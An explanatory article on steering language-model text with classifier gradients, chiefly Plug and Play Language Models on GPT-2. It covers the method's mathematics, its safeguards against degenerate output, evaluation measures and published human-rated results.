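# Steering text generation with classifier gradients, compared with activation steering

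## Controlling a language model with a separate classifier

Controlled text generation means making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as positive sentiment, a given topic or freedom from insults. Prompts give users only rough control over tone and subject. One way to get more control is to leave the model's weights unchanged and add a much smaller model, a concept classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to have the property. As the language model writes, the gradient of the classifier's score shows how to change the language model's activations to make the property more likely. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) popularized this method, which is usually called PPLM.

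Activation steering is the general name for changing those internal numbers during generation without changing the weights. Later work mostly replaced the gradient with a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers compute in advance. Since 2024, several methods have used gradients again.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that PPLM steers, has 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it and starts again. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ is a product of these predictions:

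p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of GPT-2 with 36 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

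For attention, every layer computes a key and a value for each token. The keys are used to determine how much of each value later tokens take in. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. Apart from the current token, the model's only access to the preceding text is through this cache, so an edit to it alters everything the model writes afterwards. PPLM edits this cache, whereas steering vectors are usually added to the residual stream.

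A classifier takes a text or an activation and outputs a probability. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to the activation lists how much the output would change if each entry rose slightly. It points in the direction in which a small step raises the classifier's score fastest. Steering by classifier gradient uses this gradient to change the activations while keeping all the model's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training uses gradients to change the weights. The size of the step is the steering strength.

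### Bayes' rule

Write a for the desired property. The language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text regardless of its properties, and the classifier supplies p(a|x), the probability that a given text has the property. What the user wants is p(x|a), the distribution of texts that have it. The probability that a text occurs and has the property can be split in two ways, as p(x) · p(a|x) or as p(a) · p(x|a). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(a) gives Bayes' rule:

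p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which texts are more probable, and the rule simplifies to p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x).

Suppose a language model gives a neutral sentence about a chicken dinner a probability of 0.003 and an enthusiastic one 0.001, and a sentiment classifier rates them 0.2 and 0.9 for positivity. Multiplying each sentence's probability by its rating gives 0.0006 and 0.0009, so the enthusiastic sentence goes from a third as likely as the neutral one to one and a half times as likely. A string that only repeats "delicious" might get 0.99 from the classifier, but its probability under the language model is so small that the product stays negligible.

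The classifier can be small because the language model already supplies the grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of the subject. The classifier only has to recognise the desired property, which is much easier than writing text that has it. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compares PPLM's classifier and language model to a field mouse steering a woolly mammoth. The sentiment classifier has about a thousand parameters per attribute, while the GPT-2 model it steers has 345 million.

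The rule is only as good as the classifier's probabilities on text the language model writes, which may look nothing like the classifier's training data. Sampling directly from the product is also infeasible, because it would require scoring every possible text, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens. Every practical method is therefore an approximation. The crudest is reranking, which generates several texts from p(x) and keeps the one that the classifier scores highest.

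### Why the gradient cannot act on words

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but text can only change by whole tokens, and no token lies one percent of the way from "bad" to "good". One can compute the gradient with respect to the vector that represents a token, but a step along it ends at a point that corresponds to no token, and rounding to the nearest token may lose what the step gained.

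Researchers have therefore controlled quantities that vary smoothly instead. PPLM and activation steering change activations, while weighted decoding changes the next-token probabilities directly. A third group of methods represents the text as a sequence of continuous vectors during the search, then converts them to tokens at the end.

Images pose no such problem, since a pixel can become slightly brighter, and the idea came to text from there. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, started from the same product of p(x) and p(a|x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient splits into two parts, and their update to an image x reads:

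x ← x + ε₁ · ∇ log p(x) + ε₂ · ∇ log p(a|x) + noise

The first term moves the image toward realistic images of any kind, the second moves it toward images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and the noise keeps the results varied. Without the first term, the procedure tends to produce "fooling" examples, which are unrecognisable images that the classifier still classifies with high confidence. In strict probability theory ε₁ and ε₂ are equal, but Nguyen and colleagues found that separate values worked better. This practical choice is one reason later methods have a strength to tune.

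Updating pixels directly worked poorly, so the researchers instead searched over a compressed code of 4,096 numbers, which a generator network turns into an image. They called the method "plug and play" because the classifier could be replaced. A generator trained on one image collection, ImageNet, could produce images of ballrooms and jail cells once the researchers swapped in a classifier for places. Jason Yosinski, who co-wrote the image paper, was also one of PPLM's two senior authors. PPLM moved the search from an image code to a language model's activations.

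### The alternatives in 2019

A more direct way to get p(x|a) is to train a model on it. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a control code before every training text, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews" with a star rating, so that the model learned to predict each token from the code and the preceding text. The user then picks a code at generation time. This worked well and required no approximation, but training a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips. The codes also had to come from structure already in the data, such as a text's source or web address, and controlling a property that had no code required more training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) later used scores from a reward model as the codes, and none of the other four training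 objectives they tried beat this one on both alignment and capability.

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a model that has already been trained. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the most positive of four continuations and trained a reward model on 5,000 such choices. They then fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 over two million generated continuations to increase the reward. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, kept the fine-tuned model close to the original. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's in 88 percent of cases.

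The optimal result of this training is a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, this becomes p(x) · p(a|x)^(1/β), which for β = 1 is Bayes' rule again. Reinforcement learning and classifier guidance can thus aim at the same distribution. Reinforcement learning requires a separate training run and a new set of weights for each property, while classifier guidance requires extra computation at every token. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as "complex and often unstable" and reports better control of sentiment with a much simpler training method, though this method still changes the weights.

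### Measuring control and fluency

Any of these methods can force a property into a text if the text doesn't have to stay readable, so an evaluation needs to measure at least how often the property appears and how well the text reads.

Human ratings are the most direct measure of whether a text is fluent and has the desired property. For PPLM, annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of texts for the desired property, with three people judging each pair. Such ratings are noisy as well as expensive. When two labellers hired by Ziegler and colleagues picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Even the researchers agreed with one another only 62 percent of the time.

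External classifiers are inexpensive and consistent, but their scores are on a different scale from human ratings. In the PPLM experiments, an outside sentiment classifier assigned the target sentiment to 52.2 percent of the texts from unsteered GPT-2, while human annotators assigned it to 19.3 percent. A two-class classifier has to label every neutral text as positive or negative, so its score is near 50 percent even without steering, and a score of 60 percent does not indicate strong control.

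The traditional measure of fluency is perplexity. A second language model reads the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that this model gives each token. A perplexity of 40 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are treated as better, although predictable text is not always good. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, showed that repeating a passage lowers perplexity, that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation alone can change the score considerably.

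This is a serious flaw for steering, because models that are steered too strongly tend to repeat themselves. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model steered toward carrots that repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." Across 48 combinations of model and method, the paper found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and the fluency scores of a language-model judge. Some of the fluent texts had high perplexity because their style was inventive. Perplexities published from 2019 onward therefore deserve caution, especially when a steered model scores better than the unsteered one.

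Counting distinct word sequences detects the repetition that perplexity scores favorably. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, divided the number of distinct words, and the number of distinct word pairs, by the total number of words generated. These scores are known as Dist-1 and Dist-2, or Dist-n in general. A similar measure, the share of distinct words within each text, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency in Macocco and colleagues' data. But a random list of words would score very well, and phrases with different wording can have the same meaning, as Li and colleagues note of "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". Dist-n also falls as the amount of text grows, so comparing samples of different sizes is unfair.

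Most recent studies use a large language model to rate the texts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to score each text 0, 1 or 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent text that ignores the concept scores zero. An earlier check of the same judging prompts, with five human raters, found a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and the humans and 0.57 among the humans. The check was small, and the judge's correlation with the humans partly reflects how little the humans agreed with each other. The scale is also too coarse to detect mild damage, since a text with minor flaws still gets a 2 for fluency.

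*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several biases in language-model judges, including preferences for a certain position, longer answers, a certain emotional tone and the judge's own writing. Position matters less than it did. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that language-model judges from 2026 hardly change their verdict when two answers swap places. Tone is a bigger problem here, because a judge influenced by emotional tone may misjudge the quality of text steered toward an emotion. Lukassen and colleagues also tested a cheaper type of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical judge of this type from 99 to 42 percent.

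### Why the steering classifier cannot be the judge

Following a classifier's gradient favors any change that raises the classifier's score. Text can score higher because it has more of the desired property or because the classifier misjudges it, and the score alone doesn't show which. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on a sentiment classifier's score without the penalty that kept it near ordinary language, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's score would be a poor way to detect this problem, since the model was trained to raise it. Even with the penalty, labellers preferred a model trained on human choices to the classifier-trained one in 77 percent of cases.

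Dathathri and colleagues used different models to steer the text and to evaluate it. They trained the steering classifier on film reviews from SST-5 and the evaluation classifier on film reviews from IMDB, and they measured perplexity with the original GPT instead of GPT-2. Because both classifiers learned from film reviews, they may well make some of the same mistakes, so human ratings are useful as a further check.

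The same caution applies to other kinds of judge. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models optimised against a language-model judge may learn to exploit its biases. A milder form of the problem arises when researchers use the judge's score only to choose the steering strength. Yang and colleagues do this in some tests, choosing each method's strength on the full set of English evaluation prompts, and acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic.

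## How Plug and Play Language Models use a classifier's gradient

Before drawing each token, PPLM makes small changes to the language model's key-value cache. It computes these changes from the classifier's gradient to make the desired property more likely in the text that follows. Dathathri and colleagues modelled the procedure on the image-generation method of Nguyen and colleagues but left out the noise term. The variety in PPLM's texts comes instead from the random draw of each token.

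### One token, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the user wants it to continue with something about science. Call the latest token xₜ and the cache Hₜ. From these two inputs the model computes the last layer's activation, oₜ₊₁, and from that the next-token distribution pₜ₊₁. PPLM runs this computation several times for each new token:

1. The unmodified model reads the text so far and computes pₜ₊₁, which PPLM keeps for later comparison.
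2. The model reads xₜ with the cache Hₜ + ΔHₜ, where ΔHₜ is the change to the cache and starts at zero. The classifier scores the result.
3. A backward pass computes how much each number in ΔHₜ affects the score, and PPLM moves ΔHₜ a short distance in the direction that raises it.
4. PPLM repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made between three and ten updates.
5. The model reads xₜ once more with the final cache, H̃ₜ = Hₜ + ΔHₜ, and computes a modified distribution p̃ₜ₊₁.
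6. PPLM blends p̃ₜ₊₁ with pₜ₊₁, keeps the ten most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws the next token.

This order follows *run pplm*, Uber AI's script that implements the method. The script carries the edited cache over to the next token and edits it again, so the steering builds up as the text grows.

### The update rule

The change in step 3 is:

ΔHₜ ← ΔHₜ + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ)

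Here a is the desired property and p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) is the classifier's probability for it. The rule conditions on the cache instead of the text x because PPLM can change the cache. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to ΔHₜ, so g has one entry for every number in the cache. PPLM computes the norm ‖g‖, the square root of the sum of g's squared entries, separately for each layer. The step size α is the steering strength, and at α = 0 PPLM reduces to the original model. To steer away from a property such as toxicity, PPLM follows the negative gradient.

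The exponent γ determines how much the gradient's length affects the length of the step, which is α · ‖g‖^(1−γ). With γ = 0, PPLM would use the raw gradient, so a large gradient would cause a large step. With γ = 1, every step has length α. Dathathri and colleagues use γ = 1 for sentiment, with α = 0.03 and ten updates, so the cache moves by at most 0.3 in each layer per token.

For topics, Dathathri and colleagues use γ = 1.5, α = 0.01 and three updates. With γ above 1, dividing by the current gradient's length raised to the power γ would give the weakest gradients the longest steps, so PPLM uses the largest gradient length so far in the text instead. A gradient a quarter as long as that maximum then produces a step a quarter as long. They reason that a text about science needs a science word somewhere but not at every position, so the push should be weaker where such a word is unlikely.

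### Why PPLM edits the cache

When the model processes later tokens, it accesses the earlier text only through the cache. An edit to the cache therefore continues to affect later predictions, whereas an edit to the final activation oₜ₊₁ would change only one.

Dathathri and colleagues describe the edits as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". The words "The potato" don't change, but when the model generates later tokens, it treats them a little more as the opening of an article on plant research and a little less as that of a recipe.

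For topics, Dathathri and colleagues edit only the cache entries for the five most recent tokens, which they found gave more fluent text. For trained classifiers, they edit the entire cache. In at least one public copy of the script, the mask has the ones before the zeros, so in a longer text it selects the first five tokens instead of the last five. It is unclear whether the published experiments had the same error, because the repository keeps the paper's code in a separate folder.

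### A word list as the classifier

The simpler of PPLM's two classifiers requires no training. The user supplies a list of words, called a bag of words, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives these words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log( pₜ₊₁[w₁] + pₜ₊₁[w₂] + … + pₜ₊₁[wₖ] )

The list for space, for example, has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "star". If their total probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20, the score rises from −3.91 to −1.61. The script ignores any listed word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

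Because the sum is inside the logarithm, a single likely word is enough for a high score. The gradient also favors the listed words that are already most probable, so the list sets the topic while the language model largely determines which of its words fits the sentence. The derivative of the score with respect to a word's logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability, is p · (1 − S) / S, where p is the word's probability and S is the total for the list. If "planet" has a probability of 0.015, "galaxy" has 0.005, and the other listed words have almost none, the derivative is 0.735 for "planet" and 0.245 for "galaxy".

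Steering also makes words outside the list more likely. When steered with the science list, GPT-2 continued "The issue focused" with a sentence on the meaning of life, in which "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". The score doesn't reward "philosophers", but the word became more likely because the edited cache makes the whole passage look more like scientific or scholarly writing.

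### A trained classifier and the missing next word

Sentiment is harder to reduce to a list of words, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier for it, which they call a discriminator. They ran labelled sentences through GPT-2, averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence's tokens, and trained a single layer to predict the label from this average. For each class, this single layer has 1,024 weights, one per entry of the averaged activation, and one constant.

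This classifier scores text, but PPLM has to influence a word that has not been generated yet. Sampling a word and scoring the extended text would not give a useful gradient, because a word can only be replaced by another word, not adjusted gradually.

PPLM uses an average word instead. Every token j has an embedding eⱼ, the vector that represents it at the model's input. PPLM multiplies each embedding by the token's probability, adds up the results and feeds the sum into the model as if it were the next token:

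ẽ = Σⱼ p̃ₜ₊₁(j) · eⱼ

If "delicious" has a probability of 0.7 and "awful" 0.3, then ẽ is 0.7 times the embedding of "delicious" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "awful". Making "delicious" slightly more likely moves ẽ slightly, which changes the activation computed from ẽ, then the average over the text, and then the classifier's score. The backward pass runs in reverse, from the score to ẽ, then to the probabilities and the cache. In the script, the model processes ẽ with the unedited cache, so an edit can raise the score only by changing the probabilities of the next word. PPLM doesn't account for later words, and Dathathri and colleagues call the approach greedy.

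Dathathri and colleagues credit the average embedding to Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transformer*, a method for rewriting sentences in a different style. The two established alternatives were REINFORCE, which draws tokens at random and favors those that score well, and Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the draw with a smooth, randomized approximation. Dai and colleagues note that the gradients from both vary a lot from one run to the next, and Dathathri and colleagues expected both methods to slow PPLM down. *Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the average embedding, to train a different kind of text generator.

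The average embedding gives a biased estimate, because the score of an average word is not the average of the scores of real words. The vector halfway between "hot" and "cold" corresponds to no token, and the model may respond to it in a way that resembles neither. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, derived a limit on this error for image generators:

| f(ẽ) − average of f(eⱼ) | ≤ ½ · L · ‖Σ‖

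In this formula, f is the whole computation from the embedding to the final score, and L limits how sharply f can curve. Σ is the covariance of the embeddings, which measures how widely they spread under the model's distribution. If f were linear, there would be no bias. When one token has a probability of 1 − ε, the bound on the bias shrinks in proportion to ε.

Zhu and colleagues could neglect the bias because their generators put most of the probability on a few tokens. The bias is often harder to neglect in text, where dozens of words could follow "The potato is". *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) also warns that such approximations become poor when the vocabulary is large, as GPT-2's is. The damage to PPLM is limited, however, because it uses the average word only to compute the gradient and adds a real token to the text.

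PPLM takes much more computation than ordinary generation, which needs one forward pass per token. Each update with a trained classifier requires two forward passes, one to obtain the probabilities and one to process ẽ. With ten updates, the initial pass and the final one, the script runs the model forward 22 times and backward ten times per token. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) reports that a chatbot using PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token.

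### Why the gradient alone produces nonsense

If PPLM only followed the classifier's gradient, the text would soon become incoherent. Uber gives "great great great great great" as an example of optimising for positivity alone. A real positive review contains words such as "the" and "was", which bring the average activation closer to neutral. A string of only praise lacks these words, so it can score higher than any review a person would write.

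Researchers had already found with images that following a classifier's gradient can lead to unrealistic inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from a nearly uniform image and followed the gradient of an image classifier's confidence in a chosen class. The results were mostly unrecognisable, yet the classifier assigned them to the class with 99.99 percent confidence. Their main explanation is that a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. These boundaries divide up the entire space of possible inputs, so pictures of starfish fill only a small part of the region classified as "starfish". The gradient leads away from the boundary and deep into the region, and nothing keeps the image close to real pictures.

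Repetition helped to fool these classifiers too. Many of the images that the researchers produced with a different search method, which used no gradients, repeated the same pattern many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence a little. The researchers concluded that such networks tend to learn local features more than overall structure. A classifier that averages activations over a text has a similar weakness, because an average carries little information about whether the words form a sentence.

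Teaching the classifier to recognise nonsense doesn't reliably solve the problem. The researchers added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. One round of retraining reduced a photograph classifier's median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but even 15 rounds didn't help a classifier of handwritten digits. A second classifier isn't a reliable safeguard either, because some images fooled two separately trained networks with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

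*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* suggests another remedy, a model of p(x) that would assign the fooling images low probability. In 2014 no such model could handle large photographs. GPT-2 is such a model for text, and PPLM uses it in two ways to keep the output close to ordinary language.

### The KL penalty

The first safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the modified and the original next-token distributions. PPLM subtracts it from the classifier's log score before computing the gradient, so g in the update rule becomes the gradient of:

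log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) − λ · Σⱼ p̃ₜ₊₁(j) · log( p̃ₜ₊₁(j) / pₜ₊₁(j) )

The penalty's weight λ is 0.01 in all of Dathathri and colleagues' main experiments. The penalty grows quickly when the modified model gives substantial probability to a token that had almost none under the original model. It grows much less when the modified model gives almost no probability to a token that was plausible under the original, so it protects fluency more than variety.

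At a weight of 0.01, the divergence penalty restrains the updates only slightly. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, one on topic and one off topic, and the updates raise the probability of the on-topic word from 0.02 to 0.20. The word-list score rises by 2.30. The divergence is 0.30, so the penalty is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. The penalty matters more with a trained classifier that is already almost certain of the property, because the classifier's gradient is close to zero.

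### Geometric-mean fusion

The second safeguard acts after the updates. PPLM draws the next token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

p_fused(j) = p̃ₜ₊₁(j)^w · pₜ₊₁(j)^(1−w) / β

The number β makes the probabilities sum to one. The fusion weight w sets how much the steered distribution influences the result, from not at all at w = 0 to completely at w = 1. It is 0.95 for sentiment, 0.9 for most topics and 0.8 for religion. Dathathri and colleagues adapted the idea of fusion from *Simple Fusion* (2018), a paper on machine translation that multiplies a translation model's probabilities by those of a language model.

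In the two-word example with w = 0.9, the calculation is:

- On-topic word: 0.20^0.9 · 0.02^0.1 ≈ 0.159
- Off-topic word: 0.80^0.9 · 0.98^0.1 ≈ 0.816

The two numbers sum to 0.975, and dividing by this sum gives the on-topic word a probability of about 0.163. Fusion has undone part of the increase from 0.02 to 0.20. With a weight of 0.8, the probability would be 0.132.

An ordinary weighted average would give a similar value, 0.182. The geometric mean is more useful when the original model gives a word almost no probability. Suppose a word had a probability of one in a billion before the updates and 0.20 after them. The ordinary average would be 0.18, but the geometric mean would be about 0.035.

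Fusion cannot keep the text coherent when the steering is extreme. If the updates raise a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.99, its probability after fusion with w = 0.9 is still 0.97. This is roughly what seems to happen at large step sizes. With the science list and the opening "The potato", a step size of 0.01 produced a passage about researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, the text soon became the word "experiment" repeated, even though the penalty and fusion were active. Repetition also makes the original model a weaker safeguard. Language models assign high probability to repeated text, so after several copies of "experiment" the unmodified GPT-2 may also give the word a high probability.

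It is unknown how much each safeguard contributes. Dathathri and colleagues compared versions with and without the gradient updates and with and without reranking, but every steered version included both the penalty and fusion.

### Reranking and the repetition filter

PPLM also uses the classifier without its gradient. It generates ten complete passages and ranks them by the classifier's score. Dathathri and colleagues kept the best one from each batch for sentiment and the best three for topics.

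Ranking by score alone would favor texts that fool the classifier, so PPLM first discards repetitive passages. It averages each passage's Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 (the score for word triples) and discards the passage if the mean is below 0.85 for topics or 0.9 for sentiment. "Great great great great great" contains one distinct word, one distinct pair and one distinct triple in five words, so its mean is 0.2 and PPLM discards it.

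The filter detects only repetition. A passage with varied wording can still score well for the wrong reason, particularly when the score is based on a word list, which doesn't distinguish between a word's different meanings. When GPT-2 was steered toward outer space and given the opening "The pizza", it wrote about a restaurant with "two additional space spaces, including space for an outdoor space space". This example is obviously repetitive, but a fluent paragraph about parking spaces would also score well and would pass the filter.

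### Choosing the settings

PPLM users have to choose the step size, the number of updates, the penalty weight and the fusion weight, and these settings interact. Madotto and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates, and found that responses lost their fluency once both exceeded a threshold. The range of settings that gave fluent text with the right sentiment was narrower for negative responses than for positive ones.

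In their code repository, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues recommend reducing the step size, raising the penalty weight, lowering the fusion weight or stopping the updates early if the output is repetitive. In one of the paper's examples, a text that had collapsed into "experiment experiment" became readable when PPLM stopped updating after 20 tokens. The script keeps the edited cache after that point, so the earlier steering still affects later tokens.

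Good settings for one model may also be wrong for another. The best values for the models in the main part of the repository differ from those in the paper by a factor of about five. Dathathri and colleagues ask anyone who uses PPLM as a baseline to run the paper's original models or retune the settings. A comparison that uses the published values with a different model may therefore make PPLM look worse than it is.

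## What PPLM achieved and what it cost in fluency

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2, which writes far worse than any leading model of 2026 and doesn't follow instructions. Their figures therefore don't carry over to current systems, but the experiments are still useful because they measured the effect of the gradient separately from that of reranking.

### The gradient and reranking, apart and together

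The researchers generated text with four versions of the system: GPT-2 alone, reranking only, the gradient only, and both together (the full method). For topics, they used seven word lists and 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", and generated 420 texts with each version. For sentiment, they used 15 openings, such as "The chicken" and "Once upon a time", and generated 90 texts with each version, half meant to be positive and half negative.

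Nine professional annotators judged the texts without knowing which version had produced them. When comparing a pair, they could answer that both texts or neither had the desired property, and the majority answer was used. Fluency scores are out of 5.

| Version | On topic (%) | Fluency (topics) | Right sentiment (%) | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
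| Reranking only | 15.8 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 46.9 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 3.29 |

Nearly all of the improvement in topic control came from the gradient, which quadrupled the share of on-topic texts and lowered fluency by about 0.2 points. Reranking added only about five percentage points, with or without the gradient. Almost half of the full method's texts were still off topic, and success varied widely across the seven topics. For politics, 69 percent of the full method's texts were on topic. For the military, only 27 percent were, up from 4 percent with GPT-2 alone.

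On sentiment, reranking alone did about as well as the gradient alone. With 90 texts per version, the two-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The gradient lowered fluency much more here, by 0.75 points. Adding reranking recovered two thirds of that loss, probably because the repetition filter discarded the worst passages. Using both methods also raised the share of texts with the right sentiment to 73.7 percent, a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The gradient makes the right sentiment more common among the ten candidates, so reranking has more good candidates to choose from.

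Annotators found the gradient-only sentiment texts much less fluent than those from GPT-2 alone, but perplexity did not reflect this. The gradient-only texts had an average perplexity of 41.8, slightly better than GPT-2's 42.1. Perplexity can also favor plain writing. In the examples that Macocco and colleagues examined, a correct but very simple text had one of the lowest perplexities.

### Why reranking worked for sentiment

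Reranking can only choose among texts that the model already writes. Dathathri and colleagues attribute its success on sentiment to this, since GPT-2 produces, for example, negative text fairly often without any steering. Separate figures for the two sentiments support the explanation:

| Version | Negative (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 34.8 | 3.7 |
| Reranking only | 54.8 | 28.1 |
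| Gradient only | 37.8 | 41.5 |
| Both | 72.6 | 74.8 |

Reranking and the gradient nearly tie in the combined figures, which average two quite different results. Reranking added 20 points for negative text, which was already common, while the gradient added only three. For positive text, which was rare, the gradient added 38 points and reranking 24.

Reranking can succeed only if at least one of the ten texts it chooses from has the desired property. If a share q of texts has the property, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 99 percent for negative text and 31 percent for positive text. Reranking therefore came close to its limit on positive text.

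Keeping three of every ten passages instead of one also hurt reranking on topics. At a rate of 11.1 percent, ten passages contain 1.1 on-topic ones on average, so even with a perfect ranking, at most 37 percent of the kept passages would have been on topic. Ranking by word lists fell far short of that limit.

The gradient did less well in a smaller test on clickbait, with 45 texts per version. GPT-2 alone wrote clickbait in 36.3 percent of cases. With the gradient, that share fell to 33.3 percent and fluency fell from 3.46 to 2.85. When reranking was added to the gradient, the share rose to 60.7 percent.

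### PPLM against the alternatives of 2019

Dathathri and colleagues also compared the full method with three other systems. PPLM's score depended on which texts its output was compared with. Annotators found the right sentiment in 73.7 percent of PPLM's texts in the four-way test, but in 61.1 percent when the other text came from weighted decoding. Scores can therefore be compared only within a pairing.

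PPLM performed roughly as well as CTRL, the much larger model trained specifically for control with built-in codes. Across the five topics for which CTRL had a suitable code, PPLM's text was on topic 56 percent of the time and CTRL's 50 percent. CTRL did better on sentiment, with 76.7 percent to PPLM's 70, but that comparison used only 30 texts from each model. CTRL's text was about as fluent as PPLM's on topics and a little more fluent on sentiment. However, PPLM needed much more computation per generated token.

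Weighted decoding did worse than PPLM. For topics, it multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 and then sampled from the five most probable tokens. Its text was on topic 35.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for PPLM. A word that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 will seldom reach the top five, and the method doesn't raise the probability of related words outside the list. For sentiment, it multiplied each candidate token's probability by the classifier's score for the text extended with that token. Only 18.9 percent of the results had the right sentiment, no more than with unsteered GPT-2. Dathathri and colleagues regarded this as a weak baseline, and for topics they report only one strength, so the result doesn't rule out better versions.

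Annotators rated only 13.3 percent of texts positive from the GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to write positive text, against 84.4 percent for PPLM. The PPLM paper's appendix gives 26.7 percent for the same fine-tuned model, without explaining the difference. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the strong preference that Ziegler and colleagues' own labellers showed for that model. The short openings in PPLM's test may not have suited it.

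The external sentiment classifier scored GPT-2 alone at 52.2 percent, reranking at 62.2, the gradient at 64.4 and the full method at 78.8. The order is nearly the same as the annotators', but the total gain is 27 points instead of 54, partly because a two-class classifier starts near 50 percent. The classifier was less reliable for comparing different systems. It scored the fine-tuned model at 77.8 percent, almost as high as PPLM, and CTRL at 96.6 percent. CTRL had produced its sentiment with a code for product reviews, so a classifier trained on reviews probably suited its output well.

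### Toxic text

Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on toxic online comments and used it to steer GPT-2 away from toxicity, without reranking. They first prompted the model with adversarial triggers, which are nonsensical strings found by an optimisation procedure to provoke racist output. Four volunteers labelled 50 texts for each of ten triggers. Without PPLM, 318 of the 500 texts were toxic (63.6 percent), compared with 23 (4.6 percent) with it.

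Ordinary prompts gave much weaker evidence. Each consisted of the name of an ethnic or religious group, again with 50 texts:

| Prompt | Toxic without PPLM (%) | Toxic with PPLM (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 10 | 6 | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 12 | 4 | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 8 | 10 | 0.36 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, including the increase for "Blacks", which amounts to one extra text. The triggers may also have been easy to counteract, because an optimised string depends on precise effects inside the model that almost any change to the key-value cache might disrupt. The researchers didn't test random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the large drop was due to the classifier.

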